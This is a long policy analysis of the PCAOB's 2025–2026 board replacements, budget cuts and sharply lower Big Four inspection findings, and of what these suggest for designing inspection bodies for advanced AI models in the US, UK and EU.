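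The opposing view is that the board's agenda now lasts only as long as an administration. Peirce and Roisman predicted this in 2021, and Peirce said later that year that the new board faced a "credibility deficit" that no budget could make up for. She was still at the SEC in 2026, when it did much of what she had warned against. According to the PCAOB (2026), Logothetis thanked her, Atkins and Commissioner Mark Uyeda for their faith in him. The SEC handled the change more carefully than in 2021, leaving four members in place until it had chosen their successors. But in 2021 she had also objected to any pattern of replacing the board with each administration, however orderly.

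Short-lived agendas matter most for auditing standards, which take years to write and for firms to adopt. Williams's board completed seven projects covering 24 rules and standards. When Williams was forced out, Ho expected her successors to slow this work or undo parts of it, and mentioned the new quality control standard as one that firms disliked. A firm that expects a rule to disappear with the chair has good reason to delay spending on compliance. Firms that like the current board's lighter approach cannot count on it lasting, because a Democratic president could bring in another new board in 2029.

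Individual members have been less predictable than this pattern suggests. Brown became a critic of the board Clayton appointed him to, and Christina Ho, whom Gensler's SEC chose, opposed much of Williams's programme. Neither had the votes to change the board's direction, but both made its disagreements public.

Goelzer told Ho in *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* (2026) that after the 2010 ruling let the SEC remove members at will, it became customary to replace them when political control of the SEC changed. He thinks it is now harder to see them as purely technical experts, and calls this "a different model than the one that Congress originally envisioned". The dates fit his account. The board stayed when the White House changed parties in 2009, before the ruling, but each of the next three changes of party brought a new board.

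However, Clayton hardly needed the ruling, because most of the seats he filled were already open. He only had to abandon the custom of reappointing eligible members. If Congress restored members' protection from removal and the courts allowed it, the SEC could not repeat the 2021 replacements and would find it much harder to repeat those of 2025–2026. It could still repeat most of the 2017 replacements unless Congress also set a deadline for filling expired seats.

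## Budget cuts and inspection results since 2025

The SEC began pressing the PCAOB to cut its budget six months before appointing new board members in January 2026. The resulting cuts were moderate and are little evidence of whether oversight of auditors has weakened. The inspection reports of August 2026 are better evidence but harder to interpret. They show a sudden drop in serious flaws in Big Four audits, which could mean that the audits improved or that the board became less demanding.

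### How the SEC got a smaller budget

An SEC chair who thinks the PCAOB's yearly budget is too large can vote against it, or say so before the board votes on it. On 23 July 2025, the day after Erica Williams left the PCAOB, SEC chair Paul Atkins said he expected the SEC to look at board members' pay when it reviewed the 2026 budget. As a commissioner in 2007, he had voted against a PCAOB budget because it raised those salaries by 3.3 percent.

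In October the board proposed cutting its members' pay by 20 percent, according to CFO Brew (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that on 19 December the members unanimously approved larger cuts of 52 percent for the chair and 42 percent for the others. The SEC approved the budget on 22 January. The SEC's communications to the board between October and December are not public, but it probably had most of its influence on the budget before its formal vote.

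| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Staff at the end of the year | 864 | 817 (planned) | −5.4% |
| Chair's pay | $672,676 | about $323,000 | −52% |
| Other members' pay | $546,891 | about $317,000 | −42% |

The cuts to members' pay save about $1.3 million, less than 4 percent of the total reduction. Enforcement funding fell by 15 percent, considerably more than the overall budget.

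The board had also been spending less than its budget allowed. One member calculated in PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget* that the new budget was only 3.7 percent below what the board expected to spend in 2025. George Botic, then the acting chair, said the budget continued the board's belt-tightening and thought the board could still do its job. Christina Ho voted for the budget but wanted deeper cuts, because the board had underspent its budget by an average of more than 7 percent a year since 2018.

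The accounting support fee fell by 18.4 percent, about twice as much as the budget did. The board presumably covered the difference with money left over from earlier years. If so, companies may have to pay more once that money runs out, even if the budget stays the same.

The SEC also uses its budget approval to supervise the board during the year. According to Ho, the SEC's order told the board to keep meeting SEC staff every quarter about policy and budget matters, and to send written updates on its operations. Neither requirement lets the SEC direct a particular inspection, but the board's leaders have to explain their plans to the agency that will decide on their next budget.

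### Atkins's reasons and the critics' reply

Atkins argued that the lower salaries fit "the ethos of public service" and that saving money and regulating well go together, CFO Dive (2026) reported. He also wanted the board to write a long-term plan to return to its core duties.

Kara Stein, then a board member, replied that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the board match private-sector pay because the board regulates a complex profession and needs people who understand it. The cuts to board members' pay have not obviously hurt recruitment, as the SEC filled the seats within weeks. But the budget also cut the pay of the best-paid staff, and experienced inspectors can usually find jobs at audit firms.

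Francine McKenna, who teaches accounting at Montclair State University and writes a newsletter on auditors, told CFO Dive that enforcement was "really going to be squeezed". She considered the budget one of several ways of weakening the board. The board issued very few disciplinary orders in the first half of 2026, a drop too large for a 15 percent cut alone to explain. According to Bramwell, each of the five enforcement units the board created in November is to have its own chief, lawyers and accountants. That makes it less likely that the board plans to abandon enforcement, although the same number of people may simply be working under new titles.

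The SEC has shrunk faster than the PCAOB. Ho reports that the SEC lost about 15 percent of its staff in 2025, and that some divisions lost 40 percent, including the Office of the Chief Accountant, which oversees the PCAOB.

### The 2027 budget, staff cuts and the investor advocate

On 19 November 2026 the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which Umesh reports still needs the SEC's approval. Before adjusting for inflation, that is 3.3 percent less than the 2026 budget and 12.4 percent less than the 2025 budget.

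The Financial Times reported in May that the board was weighing deep cuts. The board's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026) lists no layoffs between early September and 19 November, and the 2027 budget does not appear to reflect a mass dismissal. Staff cost the board about $273 million in 2026, or roughly $325,000 per employee. If the whole $12 million reduction for 2027 came out of staff costs, it would eliminate about 37 jobs, less than 5 percent of the total. The number would be larger if the board also raised pay. The board may have dropped the plan, or it may be reducing staff gradually by not replacing people who leave.

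In August the board was restructuring several offices and planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). The office had organised the spring meeting of the board's Investor Advisory Group, where the new chair thanked the office's staff (Logothetis, *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Investor Advisory Group Meeting*). The board has not announced that the closure is complete. The advisory group continues, with a meeting scheduled for 21 October and a call for new members in September, but its members are outside advisers who meet occasionally and cannot do the daily work of staff who represent investors inside the organisation.

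The new strategic plan is also close to what Atkins asked for. In January he said the plan should get the board "back to basics", and Logothetis used almost the same words when the board approved it in November. Thomson Reuters reported that Logothetis took the plan's framework from Atkins. The two men may simply agree, since Atkins's SEC chose Logothetis.

### Fewer serious findings at the Big Four

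The board lists an audit in Part I.A of a firm's inspection report when inspectors conclude that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The share of inspected audits listed there is the most common measure of a firm's results. For the Big Four together, that share was 26 percent in the 2023 inspections, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025.

| Firm | Audits with a Part I.A finding, 2025 inspections | Date on the report |
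|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% | 21 May 2026 |
| KPMG | 13% | 21 May 2026 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 9% | 12 June 2026 |
| Ernst & Young | 5% | 22 July 2026 |

Ernst & Young (EY) improved the most, from 28 percent the year before. KPMG's rate had been 20 percent. The board published all four reports on 13 August, together with reports on BDO and Grant Thornton, two smaller firms whose rates were 34 and 33 percent according to Thomson Reuters (2026).

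George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, asked in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog whether these results were too good to be true. Some improvement would not have surprised him. The Big Four rate would have been 17 percent if the trend since 2022 had continued, or 14 percent based on the trend since 2023. He found 8 percent implausible and suspected that the board or the SEC had been lenient with the largest and most politically influential firms.

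But the Center for Audit Quality (2026) reports that the deficiency rate fell at all six firms, including BDO and Grant Thornton, and from 26 to 13 percent overall. If inspectors reviewed about as many audits in 2024 as in 2025, the combined rate for BDO and Grant Thornton must have dropped from roughly half to a third. Favouritism towards the Big Four would not explain that drop, but more lenient inspections of all firms would.

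### Testing whether Ernst & Young was lucky

Inspectors reported serious flaws in 18 of the 64 EY audits they reviewed in 2024 and in three of the 64 they reviewed in 2025. Kramer put the odds of this improvement happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. He used the AI model Claude for the calculation and checked it himself.

The test can be reworked as follows. Suppose nothing changed between the two years, so that the 21 flawed audits were equally likely to turn up in either. Mix all 128 audits together and deal them at random into two groups of 64. Each group will usually contain ten or eleven flawed ones. The chance that the second group contains exactly k of them is

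C(64, k) × C(64, 21 − k) ÷ C(128, 21),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the results for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 0.00027, or about 1 in 3,600. A common approximation gives about 1 in 5,800, which is probably how Kramer got his figure.

Luck is still a poor explanation after two adjustments, though they make the result a little less striking. First, Kramer singled out the firm with the largest improvement, and the chance that at least one of four firms would improve this much by luck is closer to 1 in 900. Second, EY was already improving. According to a chart from EY (2025), its rate of flawed audits fell from 46 percent in 2022 to 37 and then 28 percent, or nine points a year. Another nine-point drop would have brought it to 19 percent, or about 12 flawed audits out of 64. At that rate, the chance of inspectors finding three or fewer is about 1 in 1,100.

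The calculation assumes that one audit's flaws are independent of another's, which is doubtful because auditors at the same firm share methods and training. In 13 of EY's 18 flawed audits in 2024, inspectors criticised how the firm had tested its clients' internal controls (the checks a company runs to keep its accounts accurate). In 2025 they made this criticism of only two audits. Many findings could disappear at once if EY corrected one widely used procedure, or if inspectors changed their minds about how much testing of controls was enough.

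Ruling out chance does not identify the cause, because an audit appears in the count only if inspectors select it, notice the flaw and consider it serious, and the finding stays in the report after any objections from the firm to the draft. Suppose inspectors had found ten flawed EY audits in 2025 and the board had removed seven from the draft. The published count would still be three, and the odds would still be 1 in 3,600.

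### What the firms knew before the new board arrived

EY attributes its improvement to several years of investment in technology, among other changes. Richard Jackson, the technology chief of its audit practice in the Americas, told CFO Dive that the firm had considered its earlier rate "unacceptable". EY has an interest in giving this explanation, but the timing partly supports it. The 2025 inspections mostly covered accounts for 2024, so EY's auditors had done much of the work while Williams was still in charge and had good reason to expect demanding inspectors.

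On 1 October 2025, EY also predicted that its rate would be below 10 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). A week earlier, Botic had told investors that early data for the six largest firms showed fewer Part I.A findings than in 2024 (Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025)). Both statements came before Logothetis took office in February 2026.

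Both statements weaken the theory that the new board produced the improvement, and Kramer's post discusses neither. A rate below 10 percent means at most six audits out of 64. If EY's forecast reflected what inspectors had told it by then, most of the fall from 18 to three had already happened, and the new board could have removed only about three findings. The forecast is weaker evidence if EY was counting on getting findings withdrawn.

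Inspectors may also have become more lenient during 2025, before the board changed. The House had voted to abolish the PCAOB and Atkins was seeking an entirely new board, so staff who feared for their jobs might have avoided fights with the largest firms. There is no direct evidence that they did, but the good early results are consistent with leniency.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) is consistent with both explanations. In Part I.A of the previous year's report, inspectors cited auditing standards 86 times, including 54 citations for the standard on internal controls. In the same part of the 2025 report, they cited standards six times, including four for internal controls. Judging whether an auditor tested a control thoroughly enough takes a lot of discretion, so a better method or a softer inspector would make the most difference there.

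### Which audits the inspectors chose

The mix of EY audits reviewed was the same in 2024 and 2025, which makes it less likely that the improvement there came from reviewing easier audits. In each year, inspectors chose 48 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies particular topics chose four. They also looked at similar parts of the accounts. In 2024 they reviewed revenue in 44 audits and found serious flaws in nine. In 2025 they reviewed it in 42 and found serious flaws in one.

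A change in selection is therefore unlikely to explain much of the drop, but it could explain some of it. The board does not publish how risky the 48 audits were, and inspectors could have picked safer companies in 2025 under the same label. The board cautions in the EY report that results are "not necessarily comparable over time or among firms". The Center for Audit Quality gives a similar warning in its guide to inspection reports, although its newsletter treated the 2025 results as evidence of progress.

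Randomly chosen audits would give a fairer comparison, but 12 a year are too few. At most one of EY's flawed audits in 2024 was randomly chosen, and none were in 2025.

### Whether the board removed findings

A firm has 30 days to object to a draft of its inspection report, and the board can then change the draft. Kramer thinks the report dates may be a sign that firms objected. In 2025 the board dated all four Big Four reports 26 February and published them on 31 March. In 2026 it published the Big Four reports four and a half months later in the year, and it dated EY's nine weeks after the first two. New board members need time to learn the work, but Kramer doubts that this explains why they approved two reports in May and EY's only in late July.

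Some of the delay affected all firms. By mid-May the board had not published any 2026 reports on Canadian firms, as Ellis (2026) complained in *It's almost June. When will the PCAOB publish another Canadian audit inspection*. But a general backlog does not explain the gap between the Big Four reports. EY may have disputed its findings, but the late date would not show that it won, because a finding can stay in the report after a dispute.

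The EY report also attracts suspicion because Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, all used to work at EY. Kramer asks whether all three stayed out of decisions about the firm, and notes that the board's ethics rules are not explicit on the point. If all three did stay out, the board and the SEC could probably confirm it in general terms without revealing anything about an audit.

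### Review by the SEC under Rule 140

A firm that cannot persuade the board can request a review under SEC Rule 140. The SEC can decline the case. If it accepts, the board may respond, and the SEC considers whether the finding was "arbitrary and capricious". That standard favours the board, because a finding can be debatable without being arbitrary. The chief accountant can decide requests on the commissioners' behalf.

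The board normally leaves disputed passages out of the published report during a review, and Kramer thinks it did so with its report on KPMG's 2022 inspection. Compliance Week reported that the board published that report in February 2024 with more than two dozen redactions and released the full text that spring. No redacted versions of the 2025 Big Four reports appeared, so either none of the firms asked for a review or the SEC told the board not to publish the undisputed parts.

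The board published its report on EY 22 days after the report's date, before the 30-day period for requesting an SEC review had ended. EY must therefore have agreed to early publication, which it probably would not have done if it still wanted the SEC to remove something. The other three reports came out more than 60 days after their dates, which left enough time for the SEC to consider a request. But the board may only have been waiting to release all six reports together.

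Firms use Rule 140. In a notice listing new reports dated 30 April 2026, the PCAOB (2026) said it had updated an older report "based on an SEC determination under SEC Rule 140". It did not describe the change. The SEC might have rejected a finding or upheld one that the board had been withholding.

### Why outsiders cannot find out

The Act keeps draft reports, firms' objections and requests for SEC review confidential. The board attaches a firm's response to the published report, but if the firm asks, the board routinely leaves out comments on any point it has dropped or corrected, so the public may not see the objections that succeeded.

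Neither Logothetis nor the PCAOB had publicly answered Kramer by early December. If the board did nothing wrong, the same secrecy would make that hard to prove. Kramer also complained that the board, unlike in 2025, had published no study of the improvement. On 22 October, after that complaint, the board's staff released an update on the 2025 inspections, but the Act would not let them disclose findings dropped from the drafts.

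Audit committees can ask their own auditor what changed between the draft and the final report, and the PCAOB has long said that firms are free to tell them. Congress could also demand the files. Kramer argues that the Act's confidentiality rules would not prevent this, though no court has decided the question. The new Democratic majorities will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027.

The most useful records are the comment forms, on which inspectors describe each problem for the firm to answer. Comparing these forms with the draft and final reports for 2024 and 2025 would distinguish between most of the explanations.

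| If this explains the drop | The records should contain |
|---|---|
| Better audits | Fewer comment forms in 2025, with about the usual share becoming published findings |
| Easier selection | Lower risk ratings for the audits that inspectors chose in 2025 |
| Board intervention | Findings in the drafts that the board removed over the staff's advice |
| SEC review | Requests under Rule 140 and SEC decisions in the firms' favour |

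These files could not show whether audits had improved or inspectors had become more lenient, because either would produce fewer comment forms. To find out, the board could ask experienced inspectors to review a sample of audits from both years again without knowing the original findings. If they found serious flaws in many more than three of EY's 64 audits from the 2025 inspections, and in about 18 from the year before, the original inspectors had become too lenient.

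### Logothetis's plans for inspections

Logothetis wants inspectors to focus more on firms' quality control systems. In May 2026 the board set up an Inspections Modernization Council of outside advisers. At its summer meetings the council discussed how to base inspections on quality control, how to report the results and how firms should fix problems, according to the PCAOB (2026). In September the board amended the quality control standard it had adopted under Williams.

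In June the board launched a process through which firms can consult its chief auditor about how to apply its standards, according to Gibson Dunn. This could prevent flawed audits, but it could also make inspectors reluctant to fault a method that their colleagues had discussed with the firm.

Checking a firm's system makes sense if one bad procedure can spoil many audits, as EY's results suggest. But if inspectors review fewer individual audits, the published rates of serious flaws will become less reliable. Suppose they reviewed 20 audits at a firm each year and the number with serious flaws fell from six to one. The rate would drop from 30 to 5 percent, about as much as EY's did, but chance alone would produce a fall that large about one time in 22.

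## What designers of an AI inspection body can learn

The United States, Britain and the European Union now have officials who test advanced AI models. Most of them work without a law specifying what they must inspect or publish, so anyone designing a more permanent body still has to make the choices that Congress made for the PCAOB in 2002.

### The American center and its secret framework

The main American AI testing unit is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, by October 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's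 main point of contact in government and says it works through voluntary agreements.

In May 2026 the center announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the center had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. The administration could therefore change the terms of inspection without asking Congress.

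It changed the leadership just as easily. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the center. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the department "decided to move in a different direction" while he was still being hired, and chose Chris Fall, an official from the first Trump administration. Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary that Burns had lost the job after four days. He cited reports that the White House had forced Burns out, and said many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Fall resigned in July and NIST's director became acting head.

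In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. That month President Trump also chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. In 2017, Clayton became the first SEC chair to replace the PCAOB's whole board.

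The center has also published less. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. In the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". In July the center and its British counterpart still released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But by November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

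The reports stopped while the government was setting up a separate review of new models. The executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise a licensing requirement, and Just Security notes that it cites no statute that would support one.

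The White House finished the framework for these reviews around the start of August but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor reported industry concern that other firms would stay out because they knew too little about the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

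The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the Trump administration's AI testing framework. It also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on, according to its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government agreed in September to a narrower request but then declined to produce the key documents. The government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). For the framework, it cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged government documents.

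This secrecy goes further than the PCAOB's. The board keeps its pending cases secret but publishes its rules, so a charged auditor can look up the standard it is accused of breaking. An AI developer outside the framework cannot find out what a review involves before deciding whether to join.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science department. It has about eight times the American center's budget but no statute of its own, and it depends largely on developers' consent to test unreleased models. In February 2025 ministers, who did not need Parliament's approval, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would focus on security and crime and would not work on bias or free speech.

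The EU's AI Office has a firmer legal basis. It is part of the European Commission, which can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models under the EU's AI Act. From August 2026, the Commission can also fine the developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. But the office has no independence from the Commission, which also wants Europe to have a successful AI industry.

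| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays | Who can redirect it | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center | Commerce Department | Federal budget, $10 million a year | Commerce Department and White House | No regular reports |
| US pre-release framework | President, who appoints the heads of the agencies involved | Agencies' own budgets | President | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Science department | Science department, about $80 million a year | Ministers | No reports required by statute |
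| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Commission, within the AI Act | A list of models that pose systemic risk |
| PCAOB, for comparison | SEC | Fee on companies and broker-dealers | SEC, within the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Parts of inspection reports, and final sanctions |

The PCAOB has the strongest publication duties in the table, despite its secrecy about charges.

### Proposals modelled on audit oversight

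Several proposals would give AI developers outside auditors, and some would also give those auditors a supervisor. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health care. They concluded that audits alone would not hold developers to account, and recommended a body to oversee AI auditors, a national incident reporting system, and disclosure of audit findings. The paper focuses more on keeping auditors independent of the companies they examine than on protecting their supervisor from politicians, which was a reasonable priority before the PCAOB replacements of 2025–2026.

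An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, supports that concern about companies. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one contributed. But it suggests that designers should decide who picks and pays the auditor before they settle most other questions.

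The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that OpenAI's former policy adviser Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, promotes private audits of leading developers but does not conduct them. It has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that developers already arrange, and the highest would be reliable enough to support a treaty between governments. Auditors would see confidential material and report their conclusions. No president can dismiss the institute's leaders, but the institute has no power to make developers give access to their files.

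Some state legislators want to give private auditors an official role, under names such as "independent verification organisations". An early example was California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The original bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies for three years at a time. A developer certified by one of these bodies would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its AI. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a body that lost its independence from the industry, and each body would have reported annually to the attorney general and the legislature.

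In that design, the attorney general does roughly the PCAOB's job, and private certifiers do the work of audit firms. The attorney general is elected and does not answer to the president. But if developers can choose their certifier, each certifier has a reason to be lenient to avoid losing clients, as auditors did in 2001.

New York's RAISE Act, signed by the governor in December 2025, creates a public office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the largest AI developers and report on them every year. Because the governor controls the regulator, the office is more insulated from federal politics than from state politics.

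### A developer charged over a safety evaluation

The PCAOB's procedures would work especially badly for AI because models change quickly. James Gately's auditing case stayed secret for about 28 months after the board charged him, half of that time before the board's decision and half during his appeal to the SEC. Anthropic released four versions of its Claude Opus model between May 2025 and February 2026, about one every three months. At that pace, a developer could replace a model several times before a similar case became public.

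Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can break into computer networks. Its staff let the model try each task only once and give it none of the usual hacking tools. The model fails, and they conclude that it is safe to release. But the rules require a test that reflects what a determined attacker could do. An inspection body charges the developer in January 2027. The developer contests the charge, keeps using the same test, and releases a new model every three months.

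If the case takes as long as Gately's, the body will reach its decision in March 2028 and the appeal will end in May 2029. The table shows how many new models are released in the meantime, assuming that the developer loses and the sanction would stop further releases until the developer fixes the test.

| Rules | New models released before customers learn of the case | New models released before the sanction takes effect |
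|---|---|---|
| Secret charge, sanction suspended during appeal (as at the PCAOB) | 9 | 9 |
| Secret charge, no suspension | 4 | 4 |
| Public charge, sanction suspended during appeal | 0 | 9 |
| Public charge, no suspension | 0 | 4 |

Publicity would warn customers before the next release, so they could ask for an independent test or switch to another developer. But a public charge alone would not stop any of the nine releases. Companies that used the models to protect their own networks would be at risk, and so would people who had never heard of the developer, because criminals could use the models against them. Victims of a cyberattack have no protection similar to that of investors, who can sell their shares when they read about a charge against an auditor.

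Even with public charges and no suspension, the developer releases four models before anyone rules on the case. To prevent that, the body would need to decide within three months or be able to issue a temporary order, such as one requiring an outside test before the next release. A judge could review the order within days. For an AI inspection body, the power to issue temporary orders may matter more than making charges public.

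Suppose the charge is wrong and the developer's test was adequate. Under the PCAOB's rules, customers would never hear of the charge. With public charges, the developer would be under suspicion for 14 months while its competitors released better models. A large developer could probably survive this, since customers who buy access by the month can return as easily as they left, but a start-up trying to raise money might not. A three-month hearing would help the innocent developer as well as the public.

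Disciplinary cases at an AI inspection body would probably take longer than Gately's, because he did not dispute the facts. A dispute over how hard a model should be tested would need expert witnesses, and could last as long as Cynthia Reinhart's case.

### Publishing charges and reports

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president seems likely to have the power to remove the leaders of most federal regulators. Designers who expect this to apply to an AI inspection body should write its most important duties into the statute, so that the president cannot cancel them by threatening to dismiss its leaders.

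| Design choice | PCAOB weakness it addresses | What remains if leaders can be removed at will |
|---|---|---|
| Public charges | Clients can go years without learning of a charge | The duty to publish, though leaders can bring fewer charges |
| Publication dates fixed by law | Reports can arrive late without explanation | The deadline, if someone can enforce it |
| Fee set by formula | The SEC can cut the budget | The income, though leaders can leave it unspent |
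| Split appointments | The SEC can replace the whole board | Very little in a federal regulator |
| More than one inspector | Nobody outside can tell whether inspectors became lenient | The second opinion, if that inspector has a different boss |
| State or accredited private bodies | One federal agency controls oversight | The outside body, unless Congress overrides state law |

A law that makes disciplinary charges public would need to specify which details can stay secret. Audit files contain business secrets, but an AI inspector's files might include a working method for attacking a hospital's computers or instructions for making a pathogen. Publishing these could cause the harm the inspection was meant to prevent. Criminals would learn which model to try even from a vague charge that a developer tested its model badly for cyberattacks.

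Most of this danger comes from technical details that customers do not need. The law could require the body to name the developer and the model, cite the rule and state when the alleged violation occurred, while letting it withhold prompts, test tasks and vulnerabilities. If the charge itself would help attackers, the body could delay publishing it while the developer fixed the problem. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. The delay would need a similar limit, because waiting until a problem is "resolved" could keep a case secret for years.

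Officials will be tempted to use a security exception broadly. The American government has a good reason to classify its cyber tests, since developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. There seems to be much less reason to keep every sentence of a seven-page voluntary framework secret, or to keep companies from knowing the legal authority behind it. Tech Policy Press argues that secret evaluations could undermine public trust in the United States and abroad. A judge who could read the withheld material in private would be a better check than the inspection body's own word.

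Fixed publication dates would address delays like that of the PCAOB's Big Four reports in 2026. For AI, the law could require a report within 60 days of a model's release, so that a developer could not delay the report by holding up the inspection. The law should also set minimum contents, or a nervous agency could meet the deadline with an empty report. One useful item would be the number of findings the body dropped between its draft and final reports. With that number, readers could have answered much of George Kramer's question about Ernst & Young.

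A short deadline may lead inspectors to skip long tests. It also has little force if nobody can sue when the agency misses it. The June executive order expressly creates no enforceable rights, but a statute could let a state attorney general or a customer sue over a late report.

### Money and appointments

The PCAOB uses a formula to divide its fee among companies, but the board and the SEC decide each year how much to raise. A stronger design would fix the rate, so that nobody in the White House would have to approve the amount each year. For example, if developers had combined revenue of $80 billion, a 0.1 percent levy would raise $80 million, about what Britain spends on its institute.

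Christina Ho's complaint about the PCAOB would apply more strongly to an AI inspection body funded by a fee on developers' revenue. The body's income would rise with the industry's revenue whether or not its work improved, and no elected official would have to defend the increase. A cap could limit that growth. Most of the money would come from a handful of developers, so a change in one company's sales could disrupt the budget, and the largest payers might expect influence in return. Thousands of companies pay the PCAOB's fee, so it depends much less on any one of them.

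A funding formula also cannot make officials spend the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress, but in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Fed that the bureau did not need the next payment. A law that specified how many models an AI inspection body must inspect would make this tactic harder.

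One SEC chair can replace the PCAOB's board. Splitting appointments to an AI inspection body among several officials would bring in people with different views and make a quick replacement more awkward, but it would not prevent one. The Constitution does not let congressional leaders or state governors appoint officers who enforce federal law, which rules out a board with, for example, one member chosen by the president, two by congressional leaders and two by governors. Congress could divide the appointments among several cabinet secretaries, but the president can dismiss all of those secretaries.

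Congress has more freedom with a body that only investigates and reports. Its own audit office, the GAO, is led by a comptroller general who serves a single 15-year term and whom only Congress can remove. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that an official under Congress's control cannot execute the law, so an AI inspector of this kind could publish its findings but would have to leave charges to another agency. Congress would also have to pass a law letting it examine private developers. This is probably the most secure federal design after *Slaughter*, although it would expose the inspector to pressure from Congress, which those developers can lobby.

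### More than one inspector

A second inspector who re-examined a sample of Big Four audits could have shown how much of the 2025 drop in serious findings came from better auditing. AI models are easier to re-examine than audits, because two teams can run the same test on the same version of a model.

The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows how this could work. Khanna's letter quotes the finding that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. If one government had wanted to tone down that finding, the other could have objected. The two institutes did not need the developer's permission because anyone can download Kimi K3, but they would need it for most leading American models. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the secret American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would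 rule out the most plausible second inspector.

More inspectors also mean more people with access to unreleased models, and so more chances for a leak. Developers would have to answer similar questions twice, and might give the friendlier inspector better access. A law could reduce the burden by having the second inspector check only a random sample of models. The two inspectors should not both answer to the president, as the center and the NSA do, because a new administration could then redirect both.

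A state agency could be that second inspector. The president cannot dismiss its staff, and a large state can make reporting a condition of doing business there. But states have smaller budgets and would not normally see classified tests. Fifty sets of rules could also waste developers' time. Congress can override state law, and the Trump administration has tried to restrain state regulation of AI.

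Accredited private bodies could hire specialists at market salaries, which a government agency would struggle to match. Their main weakness is that they would depend on fees from the developers they inspect, the kind of conflict of interest that helped bring down Arthur Andersen. A state could follow the Gujarat experiment by assigning the bodies to developers at random and paying them from a common fund, then having its own staff repeat some of the tests. Public charges would be riskier for these bodies than for developers, because a certifier, like an audit firm, has little to sell if nobody trusts it, whereas a developer can still sell a useful product.

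### Insulation can protect a poor inspector

Any rule that makes a good inspector hard to remove also protects a bad one. If William Duhnke's critics were right about how he ran the PCAOB, job security would have kept a poor chair in place for another sixteen months. An inspector with outdated methods could do more damage in that time in AI than in auditing. A secure leader might insist on tests that current models had learned to pass easily, or demand months of paperwork that had no effect on safety.

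There is also a case for political control of the American center. The Associated Press reports that some people expect the center to gain prominence, and perhaps money, by moving closer to the White House. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. A small technical office without powerful supporters can be independent and still have no effect. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests the company did not fear it as a regulator.

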